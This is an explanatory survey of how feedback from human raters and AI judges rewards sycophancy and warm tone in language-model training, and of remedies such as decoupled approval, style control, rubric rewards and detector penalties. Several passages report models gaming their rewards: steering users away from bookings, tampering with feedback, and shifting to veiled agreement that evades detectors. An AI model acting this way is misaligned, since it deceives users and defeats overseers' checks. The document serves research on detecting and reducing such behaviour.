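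They also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Screening often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, screening caught most harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

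These 2024 results come from small models and simulated users whose reactions the researchers had partly scripted. They show that the mechanism is possible, but are weak evidence of how often real users would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues cited Wen's experiment as support from real people, but later criticism of that experiment weakens this support. In a real case five months later, OpenAI added users' reactions to the reward for a GPT-4o update and got a more sycophantic model, though nobody has reported that it singled out vulnerable users.

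### Asking about an answer the user did not receive

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a system to learn from people it can influence. One of its examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. Such an assistant could raise its ratings by making her easier to satisfy.

Their method, decoupled approval, separates what the system does from what it asks about. In a conversation, each step would go roughly as follows:

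1. The policy draws two answers to the same prompt, independently of each other.
2. The user receives only one of them, called the action.
3. The developer asks for approval of the other one, called the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that approval. The rating has no direct effect on the action.

Suppose a user would rate a plain answer 0.6 and a warm answer 0.5 if her mood didn't affect her ratings, but receiving the warm answer cheers her up so much that she adds 0.3 to whatever she rates next. With ordinary feedback, the warm answer gets 0.8 and the plain one 0.6, so training favors the warm one. With decoupled approval, if the policy sends each answer half the time, she adds the extra 0.3 to half of her ratings of each answer. The plain answer then averages 0.75 and the warm one 0.65, so training favors the plain answer, as she would without the mood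 effect.

In general, the approval that the system receives is

d = δ(s, k) + c

where s is the situation, k is the query, δ(s, k) is the person's true approval of it, and c is the distortion caused by the action. Because the policy draws k independently of the action, the average of c is the same for every query. The training update multiplies the approval by the gradient of log π(k|s), which averages to zero over all queries because the probabilities must always add up to 1. The distortion therefore drops out of the average update.

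Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game in which a software agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent could corrupt its own feedback by pushing them:

| How the agent learned | Episodes with corrupted feedback | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
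| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which already takes later consequences into account, so the agent has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that could not tamper with its rewards. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut the rate from 26% to 12%. When the researchers penalized the agent whenever a detector caught it tampering, it learned to evade the detector, much as Williams's model found ways past the screening.

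The approval in this game came from a neural network trained on the true scores, and conversation with people is much harder. The cancellation works only if the action shifts all later ratings by the same amount. A good mood might do that, but persuasion does not. If an answer convinces the woman that her plan is brilliant, she will rate other answers higher if they call it brilliant and lower if they criticize it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that they break the guarantee.

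In the example, suppose the warm answer adds 0.3 only to ratings of other warm answers. The warm answer's average rating is then 0.5 plus 0.3 times the share of the policy's answers that are warm, which exceeds the plain answer's 0.6 once that share passes one third. Training therefore reduces warmth when the share is below one third and increases it when the share is above. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method could still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

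A more basic obstacle is that a person has to read an answer to judge it, and reading a flattering answer is what produces the favorable impression. Decoupled approval removes the influence of what the user received earlier, but not the effect of the text she is judging, which the formula treats as part of her true approval. The method could therefore help with trust or good humor that builds up over a long conversation, but not with a compliment in the answer under review.

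The user also has to judge what would have happened if she had received a different answer. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder than judging something that took place. It also makes hindsight feedback difficult, since nobody can observe the results of an answer that was never sent. Asking an independent rater about the query would keep the user's mood out of the rating, but then there would be little need to separate the query from the action.

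### What independent raters do not know

Independent raters avoid several of these problems because they know little about the user, but this is also their main disadvantage. A careful outsider will probably approve of the answer to the business plan that recommends testing demand before signing a lease, but the woman may have signed the lease last month. She also knows whether she has tried the cheap marketing ideas in the other answer, and whether blunt criticism makes her work harder or give up.

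In a follow-up to Yin's study, outside raters could tell that the AI replies offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human ones. But the researchers could check how well a reply's author had understood someone's emotions only because that person had already rated their own sadness, fear and anger, which no outsider could have done for them.

The same arrangement could work for collecting preference labels. The user would write a short note on her circumstances and what she wants from the reply before seeing any answers, so that they can't influence what she writes. Independent raters would then compare the answers using the note. Afterwards, she could also mark any incorrect statements about her situation, which is easier to do fairly than judging whether she deserved the criticism.

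The note would bring back some of what the developer wanted to hide, since people seldom describe their circumstances without revealing their opinions. A user may well write in one sentence that she has signed the lease, which raters need to know, and that the location is perfect, which could sway them. The developer would also have to show private details to strangers and pay them for their time, whereas a thumbs-up is free. For a factual question, the developer can usually do without the note. For a question of taste, such as which of two birthday poems the woman's mother would like, the woman's own choice is probably the best label available, even if one of the poems flatters her.

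## Can the effect of tone be removed from the labels afterwards?

After raters have reacted to an answer's tone, a developer can still estimate how much the tone affected their choices and subtract that amount, either from a ranking of models or from the reward used in training. The same method works fairly well for length, which a computer can count. Tone is harder to measure, and removing its effect can also remove credit for real quality.

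### Adding style to the formula

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from voters, but voters still see how long, tidy and cheerful each answer is. In 2024 the group that ran the site, LMSYS, began estimating the effect of such features from the votes themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* starts from the usual ranking formula, which is the Bradley-Terry model with one strength score per model instead of one score per answer. It then adds a term for each feature of style. With the features that the site added in 2025, the formula is roughly:

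log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁·Δlength + γ₂·Δformatting + γ₃·Δemoji + γ₄·Δsentiment

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between their answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature, estimated from the votes. The formatting term stands for separate counts of headers, bold text and lists, and the sentiment term stands for several tones. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

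For features it can count, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 (20/60) when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. A final rescaling makes the weights of different features comparable.

Length had by far the largest weight in 2024, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight of lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers presumably tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the weight of lists included some of the effect of length. The same could happen with tone. If friendly answers also tend to agree with the user, and the formula has no term for agreement, the estimated weight of friendliness will include some of the effect of agreement.

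The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

### Correcting for sentiment

LMSYS's 2024 method, *Style Control*, did not include tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added it, along with the number of emojis. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style and emotional expression. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic, highly encouraging and very cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

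The site's operator, now called Arena, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask for abuse, for instance by typing "Roast me."

If the 64% came from tone alone, it would correspond to a reward lead of 0.58, nearly five times the 0.12 in the business plan example. But these are raw win rates, not adjusted for the length of the answers or for which models wrote them, and a strong model that is also cheerful would raise the figure even if tone had no effect. In the corrected ranking, which adjusts for such things, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose noticeably.

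The categories also mix tone with content to some extent. Arena's definition of a negative tone includes being mildly critical. An answer that calmly tells the woman her cash will run out in the seventh month could count as negative, even though that criticism is its most useful part.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The experimental Llama model had already caused a dispute. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, April 5, 2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, by then also called LMArena. The score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version," not the model it had released to the public. Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

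Arena objected within days in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference," and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected from model providers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add the public version to the site, and changed its policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants."

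The Decoder (2025) reported that in the published comparisons, the experimental model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. That model ranked second on the site, or fifth with style control. The public version entered the ranking at about 32nd.

The drop from second to fifth is small compared with the gap between the two versions. Style control at the time adjusted for length and formatting, so it may have missed much of what voters liked about the experimental model, including its tone. Meta's customization could also have improved the content of the answers. Ranking both versions with the same correction would be a fairer comparison. The Decoder also cautions that score differences between models are often marginal.

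A company can also adapt to voters' tastes without any special training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the one voters like best. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims, including the claim that private testing can raise a score by more than 100 points.

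### When the correction removes quality

Chen, Chiang and Li warn that their analysis is observational. They did not assign tones to answers at random, so answers with a positive tone may also be better answers, and the formula cannot separate the effect of tone on votes from the effect of quality.

Suppose two models repair people's code. Both report the result cheerfully when the repair works and neutrally when it doesn't. Model A's repairs work 80% of the time and model B's 50% of the time. Voters ignore tone. They choose a working repair over a broken one 90% of the time, and they split evenly when both work or both fail. Model A then wins 62% of the votes because its repairs work more often.

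In these votes, a cheerful answer beats a neutral one 90% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Two answers in the same tone win equally often. The formula can therefore fit the votes perfectly with a large weight for tone and no difference in strength between the models. The corrected ranking shows a tie, although model A is much better at repairing code.

Real data would rarely be this extreme, because tone doesn't track success so closely. But when good answers tend to sound happier, the error will usually go in the same direction. LMSYS gives a similar example for length, in which a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. In the code example, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the votes would solve the problem, because anyone can run the repaired program. For advice, it would help if the developer had each answer rewritten in two tones and chose at random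 which version the voter sees. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of style, but in 2025 Arena still described its sentiment correction as observational.

### From a ranking to a reward

A corrected ranking changes how people compare finished models, but it leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on those votes still rewards cheerfulness. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that uses style control, with the same limit.

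To correct a reward, the developer has to change the scores of individual answers. This is riskier because the policy then searches for answers that score well under the new rule. An error in a ranking puts a model a few places too high or too low. If the same error is in a reward, the policy can learn to write the very answers for which the error is largest. (Llama 4 shows that the difference is not absolute, since a company can tune a model for a ranking as well.)

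A simple way to carry the regression over to training is to split the reward into two parts, one for style and one for everything else, and train the policy only on the second. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for length. Its reward model has two outputs, and training fits their sum to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Extra terms in the training objective push one output to correlate with the number of tokens in the answer and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer discards the length output before training the policy.

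The researchers trained this reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons and compared it with an ordinary one:

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Raters' choices predicted correctly, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| When raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| When raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

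The correlation with length almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But the last two rows show that the corrected reward model still did worse when raters preferred the shorter answer. On those pairs it was wrong more often than right, though it was wrong less often than the ordinary reward model.

Policies trained with *ODIN*'s corrected reward also did better than policies whose answers were about equally long, according to both GPT-4 and a panel of eight college students. The method also beat a simple length penalty applied during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because such a penalty removes only a linear relationship between length and reward.

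A developer could try the same with tone, using a tone score such as Arena's in place of the token count. In the business plan example, the tone output would account for the warm answer's 0.12 lead, and discarding it would leave the two answers tied. The researchers tested only length and left other features to later work. Forcing the remaining output to have no correlation with tone would also repeat the error in the code example by removing any part of quality that correlates with a cheerful tone.

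### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion with a causal test, in which they change a feature while trying to keep the content the same and check whether the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this test on four public reward models and five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

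They first had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of the features. In the sycophantic version of an answer about exercise, for example, the model told the user how right and insightful the question was. Rewriting can also change other things, such as by fixing a clumsy sentence, so they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version without the feature. Because the model had rewritten both versions in the pair, incidental changes should largely cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

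The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the pairs, and more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. In 2,500 pairs from the data on which all four models had been trained, when only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models strongly preferred jargon in the rewritten pairs, even though the preference in their training data was slight. A reward model can evidently turn a weak pattern in its labels into a stronger one before policy optimization begins. The calculation that led from 53% to 77% left out this amplification because it assumed a reward model that fits the labels exactly.

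The results for sycophancy were different. On average, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often than that. The flattery was blatant, though, and a subtler version might have done better with both.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer that had lost, and kept the original winner as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the average hides opposite results:

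| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

For sycophancy, conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose the flattering version less often than people did. In the new pairs, the answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, so training on them teaches the reward model to score the feature lower, whether or not it scored it too high before. A developer who made such pairs from warm and plain answers could end up with a model that avoids warmth even where it would help.

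The developer could instead teach indifference to tone by adding pairs that give identical advice in two tones and labeling each tone the winner equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula fits an even split best when both answers have the same score, so these pairs would push the 0.12 lead toward zero but not past it. None of these studies tested this method, and it would work only to the extent that rewriting the tone leaves the advice unchanged.

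Bharadwaj and colleagues cite other methods with similar aims, including a 2025 reward model trained to ignore features that raise a score regardless of the prompt. Their own results suggest checking any such method feature by feature, because flattery can get worse even when the average result is good.

### A penalty on agreement

Instead of retraining the reward model, a developer can leave it alone and subtract something from its scores. Shapira and colleagues derive how much to subtract if the aim is to keep training from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

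r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is again 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for the rest, so only agreeing answers lose anything. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

As in the amplification theorem, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers before training, and m₀ is the average among the rest. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training would not increase agreement, so the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty keeps the share of agreeing answers exactly the same as before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the original model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced.

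The same algebra applies to the two answers about the business plan, with warmth in place of agreement. At β = 10, m₁ was 3.3 and m₀ was 1, so λ is log(3.3)/10, which equals the warm answer's lead of 0.12. Subtracting λ from the warm answer's score makes the two scores equal, so the model keeps writing each answer half the time instead of moving to 77% warm answers. With only one answer of each kind, λ equals the reward gap at every β.

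With more answers, the penalty depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In the earlier example, nine out of ten agreeing answers appeal to 60% of raters and the tenth is absurd. Corrections all score 0, and the model agrees half the time before training:

| β | Agreement after training without a penalty | Penalty needed (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Just under 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.30 |
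| 10 | 98% | 0.39 |

A penalty calculated for gentle training would therefore be too small for strong training. The penalty also doesn't change how the agreeing answers rank against each other. At β = 10, the model still stops writing the absurd ones, so the appealing ones rise from 45% to 50% of all answers. Total agreement with the false belief stays the same, but a user is slightly more likely to see a persuasive version of it.

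The method also has practical limits. It only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with half of its users' false beliefs before training will still do so afterwards. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because the same penalty on other prompts would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Calculating m₁ and m₀ requires many sampled answers for each prompt, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with the penalty, and they leave open how much general usefulness it would preserve.

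### A test with a linear probe

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a penalty of this kind. They used a linear probe to detect sycophancy from the reward model's activations, which are the numbers it computes from an answer before it arrives at a score. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen so that the sum was high for answers labeled sycophantic and low for the others. They subtracted a multiple of this sum from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward from one answer to the next.

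The researchers tested the corrected reward using feedback on 300 poems. A language model commented on each poem three times: once after the user claimed to like it, once after the user claimed to dislike it, and once with no opinion from the user. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. A model unaffected by the user's stated opinion would be equally positive in all three cases, so the researchers measured sycophancy as the gap between the "like" and "dislike" versions.

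The next test used best-of-N selection with up to 32 comments. As the number of comments grew, the gap widened under the original reward but narrowed under the corrected one. The original reward model had evidently scored flattery higher here, and the penalty was large enough to reverse the trend.

This is encouraging, but selecting from 32 comments is a mild test because the model that wrote them was never trained on the penalty, so it had no chance to find wordings that the probe would miss. Papadatos and Freedman note that other researchers have found probes to be brittle, and they leave measuring how much the penalty reduces performance to later work. A comment could conceivably become less sycophantic by becoming less informative about the poem.

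### Why a detector can fail under pressure

Every correction in this section except the regression on length needs a detector of tone or agreement, whether a language model, a probe or a score produced by the reward model. Any such detector makes mistakes. An agreeing answer that it misses keeps its full reward, so training can shift the policy toward such answers. If the policy never changed and the mistakes were random, they would only make the correction less precise.

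Suppose half of a model's answers correct a user's false belief and score 0. The other half agree with it and score 0.12. Most of these agree openly ("You're right"), and the detector catches them and subtracts 0.12. But one in ten agrees in a veiled way, for example by mentioning only the facts that fit the belief, and the detector misses it. Training then has the following effect:

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training, β = 10 | After training, β = 50 |
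|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 50% | 45% | 2% |
| Agrees openly | 45% | 40% | 2% |
| Agrees in a veiled way | 5% | 15% | 96% |

In this invented example, agreement as measured by the detector falls from 45% to 40%, while actual agreement rises from 50% to 55%. Under stronger optimization, measured agreement falls to 2% and actual agreement rises to 98%. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would see the largest improvement in the model that had become the most sycophantic. The agent that collected apples in Uesato's game learned to evade a tampering detector in much the same way.

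The classifier may miss veiled agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that people often express a view through selective framing, and that neutrality can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. Tone may be easier to recognize than agreement, but a policy could replace exclamation marks and praise with something the classifier counts as neutral, such as opening each answer with a respectful summary of how much thought the user has put into the plan.

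Language models used as detectors also need testing because they may favor sycophantic answers themselves. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro which answer in each pair was better, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people. A model that prefers flattery may still recognize it, and asking directly about agreement might get better results, but a developer shouldn't assume so. Newer models have since replaced the three tested.

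A developer can lower the risk by keeping β moderate, retraining the detector on answers from the latest version of the policy, and checking the result with a detector that wasn't used in training. Collecting new preference labels on the policy's latest answers is a more direct remedy, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that it is expensive and depends on the quality of the ratings. If the raters enjoy veiled agreement or don't notice it, the new labels will reward it again. Anyone checking for veiled agreement needs to know in advance which of the user's beliefs are false.

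## Does it help to replace or assist human raters with AI models?

Besides detecting tone in answers that people have compared, an AI model can act as an AI judge and compare the answers itself. Its labels or scores, known as AI feedback, then replace the rater's. This removes rater state, such as tiredness near the end of a shift or distress from other work. Impressions are harder to remove because language models learn from text that people wrote, and most chatbots also learn from raters' preferences. An AI judge may therefore favor a flattering answer much as a pleased rater would.

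Developers try to limit this by giving the judge a written standard. The more specific the standard, the less room the judge has to reward anything else.

### Comparing answers against written principles

Anthropic published an early version of this idea in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method aims to make a helpful model harmless without using any human labels for harm:

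1. A model that already follows instructions answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The developer asks the model to criticize its answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. This happens four times, each time with a randomly chosen principle.
3. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. An AI judge receives both, together with one of 16 principles chosen at random, and gives the probability that each answer fits the principle better.
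5. These labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy in the usual way.

The method still relies on human judgment. The AI judge labels only harmlessness, and human raters compared answers for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI labels, so a rater's liking for a warm answer could still affect the reward. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the judge how to apply them.

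Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But some of the improvement may come from a better description of the target quality, which the researchers could also have given to human raters. The workers who produced the older labels had to pick the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded a refusal to discuss the subject. In the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

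The principles did not keep tone out of the reward. One required the judge to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became overly harsh toward harmful requests or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." One reply described the idea of white superiority as false and harmful, then added that the user was "valued and worthy exactly as you are." No person had compared answers for harmlessness, so raters' liking for such phrases can't fully explain the problem, although the helpfulness labels may have contributed. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation.

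### Checking simple statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a narrower method developed at OpenAI. The developer writes a policy that says which requests the model should refuse and in what manner, then breaks it into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language." An AI grader reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A weighted sum of these results then goes on top of the score from an ordinary reward model:

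R_total = R_human + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_human is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is a probability from the grader, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the policy forbids, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answer in any pair had a total reward at least 1 point higher.

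People write the policy, and in this study the researchers also labeled 518 answers by hand to check the grader and improve its instructions. The smallest grader model judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

The researchers compared three ways of training a large model. They judged the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
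|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

A score combining the two measures was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human safety labels. Gaps in the instructions had made the human labels worse. The first model trained on them refused every safe request, because the data contained too few examples of refusals marked as bad. The researchers fixed the data before making the comparison. In another experiment, some raters favored replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

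For the business plan, R_human still contains the warm answer's lead of 0.12, and adding rules about other qualities doesn't remove it. A developer would need a proposition about tone to offset it. Rules can also make warmth an explicit part of the target quality, as OpenAI's did for conversations about self-harm, where the ideal reply includes an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and they suggest leaving qualities like overall coherence to human preference labels.

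### Writing a rubric for each prompt

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The model worked from a reference answer and produced an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. It marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers converted these categories into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

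r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Human knowledge enters mainly through the reference answer, although a stronger AI model sometimes writes that too. The researchers measured its value by training on 3,500 medical prompts and testing on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

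| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so training on rubrics is good preparation for it. In the main experiments, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have done well on the test. But the method also improved scores on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed correct answers, by up to 7% over a single rating.

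The best-performing version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up points from separate yes-or-no decisions. This gives the judge more freedom. If a pleasant answer makes the judge more generous, it can raise the rating even when no criterion mentions tone.

Some answers can be checked more directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combined rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for problems with known solutions. The combination did better than either method alone.

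### Scoring the business plan

A short rubric for the meal-delivery plan could give points for saying that the marketing budget is too small (essential), saying that cash will run out in the seventh month (essential), and suggesting a test of demand before signing the lease (important). The warm and plain answers both meet all three criteria, so each scores 2.7 out of 2.7 and the warm answer no longer leads.

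Now suppose the developer adds "is supportive" and the judge finds that only the warm answer qualifies. The scores depend on how much weight the developer gives this criterion:

| Answer | No criterion for tone | "Is supportive" is optional (0.3) | "Is supportive" is important (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, complete advice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain, complete advice | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Warm, no advice to test demand | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

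With the optional criterion, the warm answer leads by 0.10. At β = 10, that raises its share from 50% to 73%, close to the 77% produced by the raters' bias. With the higher weight, a supportive opening counts exactly as much as the advice that might keep the woman from signing a bad lease.

A rubric can also make tone a factor again without mentioning it. A judge could apply "Communicates the risks effectively" to either the figures or the gentle wording around them, even though it sounds like a criterion about content. "States the month in which cash runs out" leaves much less room for interpretation. However, very narrow criteria give no credit for good advice that the rubric's writer did not anticipate.

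### Do AI judges favor pleasant answers?

The evidence on flattery is mixed. The three AI models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the flattering answer in a pair much more often than people did. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six AI judges score answers one at a time. The answers contained 11 types of bias, and the best judges generally scored them lower than clean versions of the same answers.

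The difference could come from the task, since one study used pairs and the other used single scores, or from how obvious the changes to the text were. Gao and colleagues also found that a model became considerably worse when trained on biased answers that had scored highly. A good average score therefore does not make a judge safe to use in training, because optimization concentrates on the answers the judge overrates.

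Other features can also mislead AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which AI judges favored longer answers even when they were less clear or accurate. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI judges and people. Fake references are perhaps the closest to a confident tone, since they make a claim look better supported than it is. Another study in the review tested for six cognitive biases and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

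In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much weight AI judges give to different qualities. They had 21 AI judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and also compare them on 87 attributes, such as correctness and level of detail, with the answers shown in both orders for every attribute. The researchers then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choice, much as Sharma and colleagues did for human raters.

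Judges often agreed about the answers' attributes even when they disagreed about which answer was better. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. Across the dataset, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64%).

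The weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed stable when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data. For one judge, Gemma-3-27B, empathy counted for more than correctness. The weights only describe a pattern, so they don't prove that empathetic wording caused the model's choices. But a developer who switches AI judges may also change how much the reward favors warmth, even if the instructions stay the same.

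### Do AI judges favor their own writing?

A judge that chooses its own answers may simply be right about them. Even when its own answer is wrong, the judge may choose it only because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a comparison with a second model of similar ability. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one 40% of the time, and picks the second model's wrong answers to the same questions 35% of the time. Only the difference of 5 points is evidence of self-preference. (These percentages are invented.)

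*Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the same problem by comparing each judge's scores with those of three other AI models. It finds that self-preference depends partly on the answers' style and partly on the data used in the judge's later training. The reference models can have their own biases, including one toward emotional tone, which the study did not control for.

A judge may also favor models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference and cites research that found it even when judges used rubrics. If a developer uses one model as both policy and judge, the judge may reward the policy's habitual style, whether warm or plain. Using a judge from another company should reduce this effect, but the same paper cites evidence that judges also favor models that merely behave like them.

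### How a judge inherits the raters' bias, and can enlarge it

Suppose a developer trains an AI judge on the labels for the business plan, where 53% of raters chose the warm answer. A judge that learns this preference exactly gives the warm answer a 53% chance of being better. But developers often ask the judge only which answer is better, and it then picks the warm one every time. In pairs that differ only in tone, a slight preference among people becomes nearly unanimous in the AI labels. If 99% of the new labels favor the warm answer, a reward model that fits them perfectly will give it a lead of 4.6, almost 40 times the original 0.12.

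Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, and the policies trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers got better results by limiting every probability to between 40 and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits those labels exactly can score one answer at most 0.41 higher than the other. The limit applies to every pair, so it also shrinks the difference when one answer really is much better.

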